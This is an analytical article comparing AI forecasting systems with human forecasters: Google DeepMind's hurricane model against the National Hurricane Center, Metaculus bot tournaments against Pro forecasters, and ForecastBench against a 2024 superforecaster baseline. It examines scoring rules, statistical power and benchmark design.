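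The claims had been stronger in early November 2025, with weeks of the season left. WPLG Local 10, a Miami television station, cited an analysis by James Franklin, a retired chief of the NHC's forecasters, and reported that DeepMind was the best model for both track and intensity in both oceans and had beaten the NHC's own track forecasts. The station did not exclude any lead times from these claims.

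Much of the difference comes from how one groups the forecasts. DeepMind leads at all eight lead times when the two oceans in the table are combined, by 6% at 120 hours, but the NHC leads in three of the sixteen comparisons when the oceans are counted separately. The results gave less support to the claim about intensity. In the eastern Pacific, the NHC's final intensity errors were smaller than DeepMind's at every lead time, and specialised hurricane models also beat DeepMind from 60 hours onwards.

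The choice of storms also affects the result. DeepMind's forecasts were not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the official comparison leaves those storms out. In the eastern Pacific, the NHC's five-day error was 100 nautical miles over the whole season but 112 for the forecasts in the comparison. DeepMind's error was 87 nautical miles, so measuring it against the whole-season figure would cut its lead roughly in half.

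That autumn, TechSpot (2025) reported a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, in which DeepMind's five-day track error was 165 nautical miles and the GFS's was 360. Those figures compare two computer models, not AI and human forecasters, and the GFS had an exceptionally bad year. In the final Atlantic comparison, the NHC's five-day error was about the same as DeepMind's.

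Google's model was only slightly more accurate in tests on past storms than in live forecasts, but its lead was larger. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) cites a backtest on cyclones from 2023 and 2024, in which the model had an average five-day error of 230 kilometres, against 370 for a European physics-based system. The model's live figure for 2025, with both oceans combined, was about 249 kilometres.

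WGCU's *Hurricane model developed by Google boosted with artificial intelligence showing promise* (2026) reports tests in which the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as leading forecasters' two-day ones, a gain of about a day. The gain is smaller in the 2025 table. DeepMind's 72-hour error matches the NHC's error at about 63 hours in the Atlantic and 57 hours in the eastern Pacific, so the gains are about 9 and 15 hours. The archived version used older data, which may explain part of the difference.

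### Hurricane Isaias

In October 2026, physics-based and AI models gave different forecasts for a storm in the Gulf (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*). The physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, while the AI models favoured a stronger, faster one heading for coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

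The National Hurricane Center issued its first forecast, *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), at 4 p.m. Central time on Tuesday 6 October. The forecast had the storm approaching the northern Gulf Coast on Friday but named no landfall point, so it did not favor either prediction. It warned of heavy rain from southeastern Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle, a stretch that covered both predictions.

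By 4 a.m. on Wednesday the official track passed near Mobile, Alabama, according to Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a page that relays NHC advisories. This track ran between the two groups of models. At 10 a.m. the NHC moved its track east, EconoTimes reports, but kept it west of both DeepMind and HCCA, a weighted average of several models that corrects for their past biases. The NHC gave DeepMind and HCCA more weight in that night's forecast.

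The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), from 4 a.m. on Thursday, explains the reasoning behind the forecast track. The physics-based models still put the track to the west, and the AI models put it to the east. The forecaster leaned towards DeepMind and HCCA because they had been the best track guidance that year. The forecast positions ran north along longitude 87.6° west and into Alabama.

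Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, at about 8:30 p.m. on Friday, with winds of 105 mph. Thursday's official forecast had put landfall about 55 nautical miles further west and, interpolating between its forecast points, about an hour later. The NHC's average track error in 2025 was 43 nautical miles at 36 hours and 53 at 48, so this error was close to normal. The same forecast had predicted winds of 105 mph for Friday afternoon.

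DeepMind did better on the track. Lowry reports that three days ahead, its forecast had the time of landfall right to within a few hours and came closest to Destin. The main American and European physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least a day late. But Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, told Meszaros for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that the official forecast had beaten DeepMind's on strength.

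Lowry's ranking of the models comes from HurriLab, a weather company, and uses the fair energy score, where lower is better. Energy scores are used to rate an ensemble, which is a set of runs that give different possible tracks. The score is the average distance from those tracks to the true position, minus half the average distance between pairs of tracks. The "fair" version corrects for the number of runs.

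This score rewards honest uncertainty, which the NHC's distance measure cannot do. Suppose half the runs put a storm at one point on the coast, half put it 200 miles away, and the storm arrives at the first point. The average distance to the truth is 100 miles, and so is the average distance between pairs of runs. Subtracting half the second from the first gives a score of 50. If every run had pointed to the middle, the score would have been 100, which is worse. Under the NHC's measure, a single forecast at the average position would be 100 miles off in both cases.

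DeepMind clearly beat the physics-based models on Isaias. The storm is weaker evidence about human forecasters, because they mostly agreed with the AI two days before landfall. It is also only one storm, and it drew national coverage partly because the AI did so well. Wallace Hogsett was the NHC's science officer before he founded HurriLab. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he declined to judge a new model by a single success or failure, and said that the traditional models had done better on some storms in 2025.

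### Many forecasts, few storms

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports Franklin's preliminary figures up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific combined. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the NHC's at five days, and the two were about equally accurate on intensity. DeepMind still led on track accuracy in both oceans after Isaias.

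Most of the strong storms behind those figures were in the Pacific. The Atlantic had 10 named storms, of which only Isaias became a hurricane (NOAA, *Hurricane season wrap-up*, 2026), so the September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, of which 10 became hurricanes (Commander, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, 2026).

The number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts. The 240 Atlantic forecasts of 2025 came from 13 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart concern the same storm in much the same winds. If a model forecasts a ridge of high pressure wrongly on Monday morning, it will probably do so again that afternoon. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the NHC's errors were low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa and much larger for Imelda and Fernand.

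Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If n forecasts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. In the Atlantic comparison, the 103 three-day forecasts came from at most 11 storms, or about 9 per storm. Suppose that DeepMind's lead over the NHC has a correlation of 0.5 between forecasts of the same storm. The 103 forecasts are then worth about 20.

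A stricter approach is to count each storm once. If all 103 forecasts were independent, DeepMind would need to win about 62 of them for chance to be an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard. Counting each of the 11 storms once, it would need to win 10.

A second season adds more evidence than hundreds of extra forecasts of the same storms would. DeepMind's five-day lead in the eastern Pacific in 2025 was based on 49 forecasts, and a few unusual storms could have produced it. Its model led again at long range in 2026, on new storms, so luck is now a much less likely explanation. But Google had upgraded the model by then, so the two seasons did not test exactly the same forecaster.

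### When forecasters read the AI first

In the protocol described earlier, each side seals its forecast before seeing the other's. NHC forecasters look at the AI forecasts before issuing their own, because their job is to warn people. The NHC began using AI models in its live forecasts in 2025, and its staff helped Google develop the hurricane model and still send regular feedback.

When forecasters blend the AI's forecast into the official one, the comparison no longer measures the same thing. Suppose DeepMind's model puts a storm 40 miles too far east, and the forecasters on their own would have put it 120 miles too far west. If they split the difference, the official forecast is 40 miles too far west. It ties with the AI, although the forecasters' own judgement was three times as far off. Blending could also hide the difference if the forecasters were more accurate than the AI.

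Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the NHC's Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best averages of several models, and in 2025 they were better. Their 72-hour error that year was 81 nautical miles, between DeepMind's 67 and HCCA's 87, roughly where a blend of the two would fall. According to WPLG Local 10, DeepMind is probably why the official forecasts held up in a year when the GFS, which they normally rely on, did so badly. The published errors can't confirm this, because better human judgement could have produced the same numbers.

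Forecasters could separate their own judgment from the AI's influence by recording a track before opening the AI guidance, then publishing the forecast they make after reading it. The public would still get the forecast informed by AI, but forecasters would have more to do in the three hours before each deadline. Comparing the two tracks would show what the AI added, and comparing the first track with DeepMind's would test the forecasters directly against the AI.

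A contest scored only on distance would still leave out steadiness from one forecast to the next, which the NHC tries to provide. Models can swing between runs, and an official forecast that did so would be hard to use for an evacuation. The NHC therefore moves its track gradually, and Lowry writes that it knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had much smaller track errors than the NHC's, but the early ones jumped around far more. If steadiness matters to the people who use the forecasts, the scoring rule should include it.

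### Rapid intensification

Forecasters most fear a storm that strengthens suddenly just before it reaches land. The NHC defines rapid intensification as an increase of at least 30 knots (35 mph) in a storm's highest winds in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, and they affected about a tenth of the forecasts.

Average errors can hide how well a forecaster does on these cases. WPLG Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025) explains that an AI model trained to minimise its errors tends to smooth out sudden changes. Suppose a storm has a 20% chance of gaining 50 knots in a day and an 80% chance of gaining 5. A model that minimises expected squared error will forecast a gain of 14 knots, which is not rapid intensification, even if it has the odds exactly right. Averaging many runs into one forecast, as GDMI does, has the same effect.

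The NHC therefore scores these cases with the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

Someone who never predicted rapid intensification would have been right about 90% of the time in the Atlantic in 2025, but would score zero on this index. In both oceans, the official forecasts for 2023 to 2025 correctly predicted more of the episodes than the models did and scored higher on the index. DeepMind's model was live for only the 2025 season. In *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) found that the NHC did better than every live model in the Atlantic that season, and that DeepMind's model did about as well as an older physics-based hurricane model.

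Part of this lead may reflect a greater willingness to predict the event. If a forecaster's index is 0.3, predicting rapid intensification should raise it whenever the chance is above 0.3/1.3, or 23%. Forecasters who warn the public have good reason to predict it at such odds. The evidence is also weaker than for tracks, because it covers only 23 episodes from a few storms, and rare events take many seasons to accumulate. The NHC also had failures, such as underestimating in June 2025 how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it struck southern Mexico.

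The NHC's best result was Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. The NHC predicted a landfall at category 5, the highest category, almost three days ahead, when Melissa was still category 1. Its intensity forecasts beat every model at nearly every lead time. But AI helped the forecasters here too. Norcross writes in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that a consistent Google forecast encouraged the NHC to predict category 5. Norcross had a small part in designing Google's public presentation of the model, but Cangialosi and colleagues also credit AI ensembles, along with better regional models, with giving forecasters the confidence to predict such extremes.

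## Professional forecasters against AI bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs tournaments between its Pro forecasters and AI bots in which neither side sees the other's forecasts, whereas hurricane forecasters see the AI's forecast before they issue their own. The questions cover politics, economics, science and sport, and they resolve within weeks or months. The Pros have outscored the bots in all six comparisons since 2024, but their leads in the last two were too small to distinguish from luck.

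### How the tournament works

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* sets out the procedure for the season that ran from January to April 2026.

1. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it to the bots after an hour and a half. The 173 bots faced 327 questions over the season.
2. It picked about a third of the questions at random and also put them to ten Pros. The Pros worked in a private tournament, where they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them.
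3. Once the questions had resolved, it ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered. The ten with the most points became the bot team.
4. It merged each team's forecasts into one. For a yes-or-no question it took the median, and for a question about a number it averaged the members' probability distributions.
5. It compared the two merged forecasts on the 99 shared questions that had a clear result.

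The comparison uses the same head-to-head score as the Nvidia example. With b for the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and h for the Pros', it is

100 × ln(b/h).

A negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 80%, the score is −29 if the event happens and +69 if it does not.

Only six of the ten bots that Metaculus chose for its team were among the ten best on the Pros' questions, so picking the team by performance on those questions would have inflated its score.

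The design is looser than the protocol described earlier because neither side stays fixed. Bot makers could change their bots mid-season. The Pros can use AI tools in their research, though those Metaculus asked in 2025 said learning to work as a team had helped them more. The score therefore compares AI working alone with people who may have had help from AI.

### The six results

*Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reported the first result and illustrated it with coin tosses. If one forecaster always predicts 50% and another predicts 28% or 72% at random, the second will average about −11.3 against the first, which is what the bots scored that season. The last column of the table gives the same conversion for every season.

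| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Equivalent to missing a 50% probability by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 22 points |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 20 points |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 27 points |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 29 points |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 8 points |
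| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 4 points |

The summer interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur 93.5% of the time.

The bots of 2024 made some elementary mistakes. Liptay found that they overestimated how likely events were. Events they gave about a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. Their probabilities for related questions were also inconsistent. Metaculus asked for the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies would exceed $1.5 trillion, the chance that it would exceed $2 trillion, and the chance that it would fall in between. The last two should add up to the first. The Pros' last two answers added up to 1.02 times their first, and the bot team's added up to 1.24 times.

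By the end of that year the best bot was well calibrated, but it was still worse than the Pros at telling which events would happen. According to *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking*, its average forecast was 26 percentage points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, compared with a difference of 44 points for the Pros.

That write-up reported that the bots were closing the gap, because their score had risen from −11.3 to −8.9. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reported that the score fell to −17.7 the next season. It fell again the season after, to −20.03. Metaculus later pointed out that the true score could have been −15 in all four seasons, since every season's interval includes that value.

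The bots may have been improving while their score fell. One of Metaculus's own bots kept using GPT-4o, with small changes to its prompt and news source, and dropped from 4th place to 82nd as stronger bots entered. But the Pros were also getting used to working together, and in 2025 Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions, which the bots handled badly. Metaculus also changed the size of the bot team from nine to one and then to ten.

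The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance. Better models probably account for much of it. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version. The programs built around the models seem to have improved too. Metaculus runs simple bots that search for news and then apply one fixed prompt, and the best of these fell from 2nd of 96 to 18th of 173.

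In spring the bots led by 3.5 points on numeric questions and trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions. The samples are small, and some of the numeric lead may not be due to skill. For a count such as aircraft deliveries, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers because it submits its distribution through a program, while a person has to shape a curve on a screen. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem.

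### Winning more questions without leading by much

The Pros won 64% of the spring questions, or about 63 of 99. If each question were a coin toss, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time.

One side can win far more questions than the other and still nearly tie on average score, because the side with the more extreme forecasts tends to win often and lose heavily. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, the Pros say 5% and the bots say 15%. The Pros win by 11 points if the event doesn't happen and lose by 110 if it does. They win 90% of such questions, but the bots lead by 1 point on average.

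Liptay found that in the first tournament the bots lost many questions by a little and won a few by a lot. The bots' five best scores all came on questions where the Pros had given a probability above 89% or below 11% and turned out wrong. He judged that the Pros were reasonably well calibrated and that the bots had probably been lucky.

The average is a better guide to accuracy than the number of wins, which is not a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes 60% and knows that the opponent will say 60% can win most of the time by saying 61%. Still, the 64% is evidence that the two teams forecast differently, even if neither was much better.

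### No detected gap is not equality

One reader of the second result skimmed the phrase "not with statistical significance" and concluded that the bots were nearly as good as the Pros, but noticed on a second reading that a study with a single question could have produced the same phrase. A test can fail to find a significant gap because the gap is small or because the test is too weak to detect it.

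The spring interval shows how weak. It extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which means a standard error of 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives the standard deviation of the scores from one question to the next, about 18.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of g points at the usual 5% standard, a tournament needs about

n = (2.8 × 18.2 / g)²

questions, where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% standard) and 0.84 (for the 80% chance). A gap of one point takes about 2,600 questions. At 100 Pro questions a season and three seasons a year, that is almost nine years, and the bots at the end would have little in common with those at the start. With 99 questions, the chance of detecting a one-point gap was about 8%. Only a gap of about five points would have given the spring tournament an 80% chance.

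The summer score of −0.26 is closer to zero than the spring score, but its larger standard error, about 3.2, makes it weaker evidence that the Pros and bots were equally accurate. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise spring score, gives a Pro lead of about 1.0 points, with an interval from a Pro lead of 4.1 to a bot lead of 2.1.

Showing that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes requires deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter, as medical researchers do when they set the margin for a non-inferiority trial. The whole interval must then fit inside that margin. The spring interval would fit inside a margin of five points but not three. A forecaster who misses a 50% probability by 15 percentage points loses five points, and many users would care about an error that large.

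Likelihood ratios lead to a similar conclusion for spring. Adding up the 99 scores gives a ratio of about 3.4 to 1 in the Pros' favour, well short of the 20 to 1 in the protocol described earlier. For the second quarter of 2025 the ratio was more than 100 million to 1. But the ratio can overstate the evidence, because it is calculated on the assumption that one team's probabilities are exactly right. At the end of 2024 it was about 5,000 to 1 for the Pros, but the scores varied so much that, by the significance test, a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the teams were equally good.

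### How often the teams disagreed

Metaculus picks the Pros' questions at random, so the two teams may have given much the same answer on many of them. Metaculus publishes charts of the scores, but nobody has published a count of the questions on which the teams clearly disagreed.

The spread of the scores limits that count. When one team says 70% and the other says 30%, the score is 85 points in favor of one team or the other, whatever the outcome. The squares of the 99 spring scores add up to about 32,400, and each such question would add about 7,200 to that total. So the teams can have split 70 to 30 on at most four questions. At the end of 2024, at least nine questions had scores that large.

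The teams' forecasts have therefore become much more alike, which limits the test as much as the number of questions does. When two sets of forecasts are close, the team with the right probabilities can expect to lead by about half the variance of the log ratio between the forecasts. For spring, that is 0.182²/2, or a little under 2 points. Even if the Pros had known every probability exactly, 99 questions would probably have been too few to show that their forecasts were better.

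Looking only at the biggest disagreements after the results are known does not show who forecasts better, because even a good forecaster looks bad when judged on the five worst misses out of a hundred. Metaculus listed the five questions from late 2024 on which the leading bot did worst against the Pros, including the one about Miami and Anchorage. By the bot's own probabilities, the chance of all five outcomes was about 1 in 4,300. Metaculus also listed the bot's five best questions, including the one about Nvidia, and the chance of those five outcomes was about 1 in 2,100 by the Pros' probabilities.

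Metaculus could separately score the questions on which the teams' forecasts differed by, say, 20 percentage points or more. This would be fair to both sides because the questions would be chosen by the size of the disagreement, regardless of the outcome. Metaculus already has the forecasts and often shares data with researchers.

### The Metaculus Cup

The bots have attracted more attention in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with people. Metaculus adds topical questions every week, about fifty per season, and is offering $5,000 in prizes for the Cup that ends on 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

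Astral Codex Ten reported that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Cup and a bot from Preseen, a forecasting company, came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points. Two people followed with 621 and 588, and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compared such standings to exhibition results, even though he works with Preseen and so had little reason to play them down. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cited the Cup and a benchmark whose human forecasts date from 2024 as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance".

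The winner of a large tournament is both good and lucky. In the spring tournament, the best Pro's scores had a standard deviation of about 32 points from question to question. If 54 equally good forecasters each answered 50 questions with that much variation, the luckiest would finish about 10 points per question above their true level. The best and worst of the ten Pros that season were less than 7 points apart. In August, laertes led the Cup by 40 points in total. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), another bot once lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake about units.

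A forecaster's rank also depends on which entrants are counted. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But points are totalled across questions, and most entrants answered only some of them. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, in the lower half.

Ranks can also mislead in the Pros' favour. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on the 99 shared questions from spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, although the two teams were almost level. One reason is that combining bots' forecasts improves their score. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 or better. Another reason is that some bots missed questions. Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average overall but ranked 15th because it answered only 71 questions. In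 summer, only four Pros finished above every bot, though the team score hardly changed.

The team comparison avoids most of these problems because Metaculus sets the rule for choosing the teams in advance and reports one main result. In the Cup, people can wait for the results before choosing which bot to discuss, and a company that enters several bots can advertise the best one. The bots may also benefit from their human competitors' forecasts, since the main Metaculus site shows participants the crowd's forecast after a time. Liptay lists the lack of a crowd forecast as one of the strengths of the bot tournaments.

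A bot's rank can be unstable. Laertes led the Cup in August, and in spring it had done well enough on the bots' own questions to make the team of ten, but it did not finish in the top twenty on the 99 questions it shared with the Pros. Its maker may have improved it by the summer, or it may have been unlucky in spring and lucky in August. The standings are not enough to tell which.

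## ForecastBench and its 2024 human baseline

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024. Metaculus instead brings in human forecasters every season, so both sides answer the same questions. ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks and adjusts their scores to account for differences between the question sets. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The superforecasting company Good Judgment disputed this.

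### How a round works

Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether the Philippines would have more riots in the month before 27 December 2025 than in an average month of the past year. The other half are "market questions" from Metaculus, the RAND Forecasting Initiative and the prediction markets Manifold and Polymarket. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards a system's overall score.

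The Institute picks the questions ten days ahead and records the probability that the market or the site's forecasters currently give each market question. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, it publishes the list at midnight and accepts forecasts until the end of that day. A system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, because its score is too unstable before then. A preliminary leaderboard ranks newcomers after about ten days, using only dataset questions. Most long-range questions have not resolved yet, so the scores mainly reflect short-range forecasts.

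The human forecasts come from a single round. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, gave 39 superforecasters a random sample of 200 questions from the benchmark and found that they clearly beat the best AI system of the time. About eight superforecasters answered each question, and the benchmark uses their median answer.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Raw Brier scores from different years would favour whoever had the easier questions. On market questions, the Institute therefore subtracts the score that the market price earned on the day forecasts were due:

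adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score.

A negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. In this invented example, both events happen.

| | Market price | Forecast | Forecaster's Brier | Market's Brier | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2024 question | 60% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| AI system, 2026 question | 90% | 92% | 0.0064 | 0.01 | −0.0036 |

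The AI system has a much lower Brier score than the superforecasters, but the superforecasters improved on the market price by more. On the 57 of their real market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market price scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. These figures come from a pseudonymous analyst's recalculation of the benchmark's market scores (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*).

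The example also shows a weakness of the method: forecasters who get more uncertain questions can beat the market by more. On the second question, even a perfect forecast could gain only 0.01. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. But Dominus estimated that adjusting for the mix of questions would change the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

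Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of forecasters who answered more than one set. Suppose that in 2024 the superforecasters scored 0.10 and AI system A scored 0.14 on the same questions. A year later, A scores 0.18 on a new set and a newer system B scores 0.15. If A's ability has not changed, the new questions are harder by 0.04, so B would have scored about 0.11 on the old ones, slightly worse than the superforecasters. The Institute makes all these comparisons at once by fitting a model in which each score is the sum of a number for the forecaster's ability and a number for the question's difficulty.

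This estimate assumes that A is still as good as it was. If A has become worse by 0.01 because its knowledge is a year older, the new questions are only 0.03 harder and B's estimated score is 0.12. The Institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty once the model's training cutoff is more than a year old. But comparing scores from 2024 and 2026 then requires a longer chain of models, and each link adds error. Even GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters did. In the Institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by raw Brier score.

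The leaderboard shows these results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. On market questions, the Institute first adds the average difficulty of all the questions to the adjusted score, so the total resembles an ordinary Brier score. A reader of the post asked whether the index is a proper score, since on a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration. The Institute averages over many questions before taking the square root, so the incentive to exaggerate is very small.

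### The July 2026 result

In autumn 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in AI scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. By the following spring, the same method gave a date in 2027, although both projections had wide margins of error. The Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared in July 2026, before either projected date.

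The leading system came from Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. A one-sided test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The same test gave 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

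As with the Metaculus results, these p-values do not show that the two sides are equal. The Institute says only that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The Institute thinks these questions are in some ways the better test of judgement, because many are about one-off events, where looking up past data helps less.

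That lead could easily be due to chance. By 11 August, Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was −0.0220, and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. Dominus's 95% intervals imply a standard error of about 0.009 for each score, so the difference of about 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012.

The human baseline is too small as well as too old. Testing the AI system on more questions would not help much, because about half of the uncertainty comes from the superforecasters' 57 questions. Even with an exactly known score, an AI system would have to beat the market by about twice as much as the superforecasters did for its lead over them to be statistically significant.

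### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's strongest objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they had to answer many questions in little time, and that even the company's simplest jobs typically use at least 16 superforecasters per question.

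The Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable as the forecasts age. It promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Alexander, who had recently talked to people at the Institute, was still citing the July announcement in mid-November. The Metaculus Pros do work as a team and answer new questions each season, and Wilson could not detect a lead for them either. Wilson's finding makes parity more believable, at least on short-range questions.

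An old baseline could also underrate the AI systems. The adjustment assumes that the market was as difficult to beat in 2026 as in 2024. But Astral Codex Ten describes an AI trader that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, a prediction market, and used up the easy profits there. If AI traders have made prices more accurate on the sites that ForecastBench uses, beating those prices by 0.0173 is harder now than it was in 2024.

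Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a participant in one of the Institute's surveys, who expected that with enough evaluations "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". The Institute warns that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, but it calculates its p-values by comparing one system at a time with the superforecasters.

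By Dominus's figures, 437 of the 527 entries (which include the superforecasters) were significantly worse than the market price on a simple test. If the other 90 were exactly as good as the price, about two would look significantly better by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that did. Dominus still takes both results seriously because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its standard in 2024, but a weaker one for Cassi, which the Institute singled out because its system already topped the leaderboard.

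Good Judgment also noted that early AI leads had faded. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but by 13 April only one was. The Institute replies that these rankings are provisional but fairly stable, though the April reversal suggests that small leads are less so. By July, however, 17 entries were ahead, and AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, so Good Judgment's objection is now much weaker.

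In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters still had a large lead on market questions. Their Brier score was about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system, an error Good Judgment described as about 50% larger. Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters on 29 June, so Good Judgment's objection no longer holds for the ranking.

The figure of 50% was also misleading, because it depended on the average difficulty that the Institute adds to every score. In April this average was about 0.056, so the adjusted scores before it was added were about −0.017 for the superforecasters and +0.002 for the AI. By August the average had risen to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. Adding it to the same adjusted scores would have given 0.060 and 0.079, making the AI's error only a third larger. For the same reason, the superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3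 to 75.6 over those months, although none of their forecasts had changed. The gap of 0.02 between the adjusted scores doesn't depend on the average, so it is the better figure to compare across dates.

Good Judgment's last complaint is about the questions. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is closer to a dataset question than to the unfamiliar political situations Good Judgment's clients ask about. The Institute plans to update its dataset questions and add questions answered with a range of values. Those changes would broaden the test but would not show how AI systems do on unfamiliar political situations.

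### Repeating the market price

AI systems on the main leaderboard receive the market price with each market question, so they can score quite well by repeating it. GPT-4.5, whose forecasts followed the prices almost perfectly, gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. When the Institute ran its own basic models, their median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Even with the price, they scored worse than they would have by copying it.

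| Forecaster | Adjusted score | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copying the price supplied, ten days older | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

Copying market prices alone would therefore not have put Cassi's system level with the superforecasters, though its lead over those prices could be luck. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one explained a forecast by saying that the market's 36% seemed about right.

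A better way to look for added information is to mix the AI's forecast with the price and see whether the mixture beats the price alone. Give the AI's forecast a weight w and the price a weight 1 − w. Write A for the AI's Brier score, M for the market's, and C for the average product of their errors on the same questions. The mixture's Brier score is

w²A + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)C.

If C is smaller than M, giving the AI a little weight improves the score. A system that copies the price makes the same errors as the market, so C equals M and mixing the two forecasts does not improve the score. Adding random changes to the price does not help either, because on average they don't offset the market's errors.

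A system can score worse than the market and still pass this test. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) backtested an AI system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The AI scored 0.126 against the market's 0.111, but a mixture with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106. The researchers checked each mixture on a question they had not used to choose the weights. These figures imply that C was about 0.096, so the AI and the market often made different errors.

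The test should use the market price from the same moment as the forecast. Otherwise the AI gets credit for newer information, which may include a newer price. The test should also correct the price for any general bias. If prices are usually too close to 50%, a system could pass by moving each one towards the nearer of 0 and 100%, without learning anything about the individual questions.

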